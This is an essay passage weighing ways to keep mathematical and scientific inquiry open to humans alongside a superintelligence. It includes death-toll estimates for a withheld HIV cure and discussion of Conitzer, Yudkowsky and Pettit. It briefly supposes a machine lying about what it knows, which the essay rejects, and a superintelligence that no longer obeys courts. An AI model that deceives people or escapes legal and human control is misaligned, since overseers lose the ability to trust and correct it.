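Companies could also delay publication, holding each result for, say, five years. The delay would have to bind everyone who runs a capable machine, because a single company that publishes early ends the protection for all. The companies might consent, but the people waiting for the results have no say unless a legislature gives them one. A company can be honest by announcing that it has a proof and when it will publish it, but a mathematician who knows that a proof is due in March has little reason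 to start work in January. Five years is long enough for most doctorates but a year too short for her theorem. The delay prevents disclosure only until publication, and at best it postpones displacement.

A government could instead close whole fields to the machine. If everyone obeyed, the machine would never have the answers, which would prevent silent knowledge as well as disclosure and displacement. Such a ban needs no deception, but it binds everyone who runs such a machine, in every country, whether or not they agreed. It is also very hard to enforce, because discoveries can be by-products of other work. Claude's August 2026 result about the zeros of the zeta function came from a failed attempt at something else, and a superintelligence that designed secure codes would probably do some number theory along the way. Inspectors could check what a company publishes far more easily than what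 its machine works out in passing.

People could also form communities that live or work without the machine's answers. These communities bind only their members, all of whom, except the children, chose to join. Silent knowledge remains, because members know that the machine has the answers. But they need one another's lemmas again, which was not true of Seeker when he chose on his own not to look. The community prevents disclosure and displacement among its members for as long as it can keep the machine's answers out.

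Children and medicine are the difficult cases. A child who grows up in such a community needs enough schooling to be able to leave, for the reasons Feinberg gave in discussing the Amish, and a child with leukaemia needs the machine's treatment whatever her parents have agreed to. A community that gave up only the machine's help with mathematics would avoid most of these problems.

Finally, the machine could withhold its answers from everyone indefinitely. A majority might vote for this, but it would also bind the minority and later generations, who would not have consented. The machine would have to lie about what it knew or refuse to discuss a whole field. Lying fails because, like the staged institute, it would leave researchers with false beliefs about what their work had achieved.

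An open refusal to share answers would prevent disclosure. It would also prevent displacement, because people would still have a reason to keep working. The mathematician's contribution would be intact, but a medical researcher's cure would save lives that were in danger only because the machine had withheld it.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Who consents | Deception | Cost to outsiders | What it prevents |
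|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on request | The machine and its owner | Each person, by asking or not | None | Small | Disclosure, until somebody talks |
| Delay before publication | Everyone who runs a capable machine | Perhaps the companies | None if they announce it | All the benefit of the answer for the length of the delay | Disclosure for a time; displacement for a time at best |
| Closed fields | Everyone who runs a capable machine | Perhaps a legislature | None | Every answer in the field and whatever would have followed from it | All three, if people obey |
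| Communities without answers | Members | Members, but not their children | None | Very little | Disclosure and displacement among members |
| Withholding from everyone | All of humanity | At most a majority | Lying, or a refusal that covers a whole field | Every answer, with no end date | Disclosure and displacement |

### A cure held back for five years

Reserving a problem for human researchers can do enormous harm to people outside the research. About 570,000 people died of AIDS in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *World HIV fight under pressure despite progress*, which cites UNAIDS's annual report, *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). Suppose a machine finds a cure and its owner withholds it for five years so that human researchers can look for it themselves. At the 2025 rate, about 2.85 million people would die in that time. Deaths fell by 5% from 2024 to 2025, and if they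 kept falling at that rate, the total would be about 2.45 million, though funding cuts could raise it.

A cure would not save all these people, because it might not reach many of those who already lack treatment. allAfrica's *Access Is Key to Ending Aids, UN Warns, in Call to Action* (2026) reports that nearly nine million of the 41 million people with HIV had no treatment in 2025, although effective drugs have existed for decades.

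Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the middle of the twentieth century, yet it killed 1.13 million people in 2025, according to World Health Organization figures in allAfrica's *Tuberculose* (2026). Even so, the same WHO report estimates that treatment has saved 86 million lives since 2000, according to Tribune Online's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026). That is about 3.3 million a year, so about 16.5 million more people would have died in five average years without treatment.

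Slow distribution does not justify waiting either. If a cure takes ten years to reach everyone it will ever reach, a five-year delay moves the whole rollout back five years. The extra deaths are spread over a longer period than if the cure reached everyone at once, but if the disease would otherwise kill the same number every year, the total is the same.

Even on a very cautious estimate, in which the cure would prevent only one AIDS death in ten, the delay would lead to 285,000 deaths. Suppose it also gave 100,000 researchers five years each of work that the machine would otherwise have done. That is nearly three deaths for each researcher. It is hard to imagine a researcher asking for this, especially since many people study HIV to prevent those deaths. If human researchers found the cure after one year, the cautious estimate would fall to 57,000 deaths, which is still more than half a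 death per researcher.

The 285,000 deaths would fall mostly on the 41 million people who have HIV, about one in 140 of whom would die over five years. A defender of the delay could say that we should also count everybody else who is glad to belong to a species that finds things out. Spread over eight billion people, the deaths amount to a risk of about one in 28,000 each, which is smaller than the risk many people run by driving. But people with HIV would not have agreed to the risk in exchange for a benefit to themselves, as drivers do when they choose to make a journey.

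### A theorem with no known use

The same calculation comes out very differently for a theorem with no known use. If a company withholds the proof for five years, nobody dies, as far as anyone can tell. Curious people and mathematicians who want to build on the result have to wait. Perhaps a thousand mathematicians would like to look for the proof themselves and fifty thousand people would rather read it now. Their interests are similar in kind, and a vote or a compromise could settle the matter fairly. If nothing else were at stake, people could reserve pure mathematics for themselves with little harm.

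The history of compressed sensing makes this less certain. An MRI scanner builds its picture from many measurements, and the patient has to lie still while it takes them. Compressed sensing reconstructs a picture from far fewer measurements than seem necessary. In *From Blackboard to Bedside*, Donoho (2017) gives the example of a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 dots, which contains a million unknown values. The picture can also be described as a sum of simple patterns called wavelets, and in his example only 10,000 of the million wavelets have nonzero amounts. In that case, 100,000 random measurements are almost certainly enough, rather than the million one would expect to need.

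Those measurements fit many pictures, so the method chooses the one whose wavelet amounts have the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. Suppose there are two unknown amounts, *x* and *y*, and the only measurement is that *x* + 2*y* = 4. The smallest sum is 2, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 2. Minimizing the straight-line distance from zero would instead give *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 1.6. Minimizing the sum tends to set amounts to zero, so it tends to find the right picture when most of the true amounts are zero.

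Donoho, one of the method's inventors, traces part of the theory to geometry from the 1960s. The method works if a random flat slice through a space of a million dimensions is very unlikely to hit a certain cone. Harold Ruben had extended Gauss's formula for the area of a spherical triangle to higher dimensions, and Branko Grünbaum had studied the chance that a slice and a cone meet. MRI scanners did not yet exist, so a committee looking for a harmless field to reserve for humans in 1965 might well have chosen this one.

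In the 2000s Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others proved that the method would work under certain conditions. Some groups had already produced faster scans in experiments, but most MRI researchers were unsure how far those results would generalize, and the theorems persuaded some of them to commit to the method. In 2009 a Stanford group reported cutting typical scans of children from 8 minutes to 70 seconds, so fewer children needed sedation. In 2017 the US regulator approved two products that made some heart and brain scans 8 to 16 times faster.

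Donoho told this story at a briefing for the US Congress on the value of funding mathematics, so he had a reason to make the path from theorem to hospital look direct. By his own account, Candès and Tao reached their results by means other than the geometry of the 1960s. Closing that branch of geometry might therefore not have delayed the scanners. But this makes it even harder to identify a field that could be closed without harm, because more than one route led to the same invention.

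The harm from a delay here is harder to measure than the harm from withholding a cure. Americans had about 40 million MRI scans a year when Donoho spoke. If one scan in ten could have saved as much time as the children's scans did, a five-year delay would have wasted about 2.3 million hours of scanner time. Donoho's son was training as a neurosurgeon at a county hospital where the waits were so long that he sometimes had to open a patient's skull without a scan. Nobody can reliably estimate the number of deaths, but it is hard to believe that no patients came to harm.

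One remedy would be to release a reserved theorem as soon as somebody needs it, but engineers would have to know what the theorem said to realize that they needed it. No MRI engineer in 1995 would have thought to ask for a formula about cones. A superintelligence could recognize the use itself and design a better scanner without publishing the mathematics. But the scanner's software would contain the method, and engineers who studied it could work out the theorem. The theorem would stay secret only if they couldn't understand their own machine, which would put them in the position of Chiang's scientists.

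It therefore matters a great deal how many theorems are reserved for humans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one apparently useless theorem in 100,000 leads to something that saves 1,000 lives a year. Holding back twenty theorems for five years would then lose one life on average, while closing a field of 100,000 theorems for the same period would lose 5,000. The case for reserving a short list of theorems is much stronger than the case for reserving a whole field.

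David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, gives a different reason to keep people working. In *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a commentary first published on The Conversation, he argues that current AI would not have known to ask the questions that led to compressed sensing. If he is right, human mathematicians are still worth paying for their questions, and nobody has to hide answers from them. But this reason would no longer hold if a machine asked better questions than people do.

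### A fixed list of problems

Unlike a whole field, a short list can include only questions that somebody has already thought of. This is a drawback because the goals of Levy's open-ended projects change as people pursue them. A list drawn up in 1900 could have included the Riemann hypothesis, but not the question of how few measurements an MRI scanner needs.

When a mathematician solves a problem on the reserved list, she will probably find new questions that aren't on it. If those are added, the list keeps growing, and so does the loss from withholding the machine's answers, which nobody can estimate. If they are left out, the machine may answer each one as soon as she asks it. She could still solve the listed problems, but she would lose the part of research in which one result leads her to the next. Reserving a list of problems might therefore do quite well at protecting the kind of achievement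 Bradford describes, but it would not provide the kind of meaning Levy has in mind.

Conitzer's analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* helps explain the difficulty. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve their interests. The ants stand for us and the humans for a superintelligence. He asks how we could give such a machine sensible instructions, not how to protect research, but several of his arrangements resemble those above.

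He presents them as memoirs by the humans. In one, the humans may only inform the ants. They can tell the ants where to find food but can't make them understand infectious disease, so the ants die when a fungus arrives. Answers on request have the same limit, since a cure doesn't help people who can't follow the instructions. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways the ants would recognize. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

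The closest match to a fixed reserve is a memoir in which the Ant Hill is sacred. The humans fill laboratories on Mars with scientists who work to keep the ants safe, but may not alter an ant hill's structure or move the ants into space. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even if their hills had to be slightly different. The ants can't say so because they don't know what a planet is. People who reserve certain questions for themselves may likewise be protecting the only kinds of inquiry they can imagine and shutting themselves out of better ones.

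The best reply is that people, unlike ants, can learn from one another through language. No amount of explanation will teach an ant what a planet is, but people might come to understand most of what matters with a machine's help. They could then change the rules of the reserve when they learned what they were missing. Conitzer considers this reply but suspects that some important things are permanently beyond human brains. He points out that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its invention. This example doesn't prove much, because physicists use the theory every day and can explain a great deal with it, which would satisfy most of Hills's tests of understanding.

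Conitzer also explicitly assumes that human brains will stay roughly as they are, setting aside the possibility that people might merge with machines or otherwise improve their minds. Without that assumption, people could be more like ants who are able to learn astronomy. As an alternative to a reserve, they could extend their own abilities and move on to questions that nobody can yet ask.

### Yudkowsky and the extra lion

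Yudkowsky, who thinks a rediscovery should bring as much joy as a discovery, prefers this open-ended kind of development. *Amputation of Destiny* discusses the Culture, a rich and peaceful civilization in Iain M. Banks's novels. Superintelligences called Minds run its ships and cities and give people almost anything they ask for. The one desire the Culture can't satisfy within its own society is "the urge not to feel useless", so it sends people to improve less advanced civilizations. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor solution because the Minds could do that work faster and better.

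Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children are supposed to be the heroes of *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, but Aslan raises the army and defeats the witch, and the children matter little to the outcome. Yudkowsky thinks people lose the leading role in their own history simply because the Minds are there, so a law against meddling in human affairs would not answer his complaint. He would either keep superintelligences off the "local playing field" or give people different emotions so that they didn't mind. He would also let people grow into Minds themselves, at whatever pace made for a good life.

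This is a strong objection to protecting human inquiry as a favour. If the Minds left a few theorems for people to prove, Yudkowsky would presumably regard this as another of the "cute little roles" that are supposed to give people's lives meaning. *the culture novels as a dystopia*, a critical essay, makes a similar point about the Culture's human secret agents. It argues that the Minds could build more effective ones whenever they liked, and that they treat people more like pets than independent agents.

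Yudkowsky's own proposal doesn't fully meet his objection. He suggests starting with a superintelligence that has no experiences and is not a person, so that no greater person would overshadow humans. But an unconscious machine could still prove every theorem in number theory, leaving none for people to prove first.

One of Yudkowsky's readers objects that if people can grow into Minds, somebody among six billion will want to become one immediately, and the first to do so will overshadow everyone else just as the machine did. The only way to prevent this is to stop people from becoming cleverer than their neighbours are ready for, which the reader calls an odd moral stance. This seems to be the best reply to Yudkowsky because it applies to the world he wants as well as the one he criticizes. Limiting how fast people can become more intelligent would also create a new kind of reserve, one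 that protects slower people by making ambitious people wait.

Other readers defend the Minds. One argues that people need them for protection against would-be conquerors, who have destroyed many civilizations. *The Culture*, an encyclopedia article on the novels, quotes a commentator who thinks that only benign machines beyond human control could hold such a free society together. The point about protection also applies to disease, since a patient would want a Mind's help even if a mathematician didn't.

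### Living by permission

A reader called conscious bob reminds Yudkowsky that people leave and join the Culture all the time, and that it sometimes splits. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks writes that it began as a loose federation of ships and habitats that wanted independence from states and companies. Both points matter to whether people lose something when they can inquire only because someone stronger allows it.

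The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could change his mind. On this view, mathematicians in a reserve would lose some freedom even if the machine always kept its promise. How much they lost would depend on what they could do if it broke that promise. If a human company published a theorem that the law had reserved, the mathematicians could sue. A lawsuit would not work against a superintelligence that no longer obeyed courts, so they would have to rely on limits that people had built into it while that was still possible.

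Mathematicians already need permission of a sort from universities and governments, which can close their departments. But a mathematician who loses her job in one country can look for another elsewhere, and voters can replace a government. If one superintelligence ran everything, she would have nowhere else to go. People in the Culture are better off in this respect, if they really can leave and manage without the Minds.

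Permission doesn't make the work any less genuine. A father who is good at crosswords might leave one corner of the puzzle for his daughter every Sunday. She really solves it, and knowing that he could have done it in a minute needn't spoil her pleasure. At forty, though, she would probably want something that didn't depend on his leaving it for her. Bradford would count her solution as an achievement if it was hard enough, but Pettit could still say she lacked independence.

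The arrangements also differ in how much they depend on permission from others. If a machine withholds answers from everyone, people can inquire only for as long as it chooses to withhold them. A community that does without the answers sets its own rule and needs outsiders only to leave it alone. Outsiders could easily interfere, however, since a single headline would be enough to give away a theorem.

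Open-ended development does not require the machine to withhold answers, so patients would lose nothing. A woman who doubled her mathematical ability might still find that the machine had already proved everything she could now prove. But she would have some chance of catching up, unlike Wald's students of the aliens. If Bostrom is right that safely editing a brain requires a mature superintelligence, though, such improvements will come only after the machine has had plenty of time to answer the questions people can ask now.
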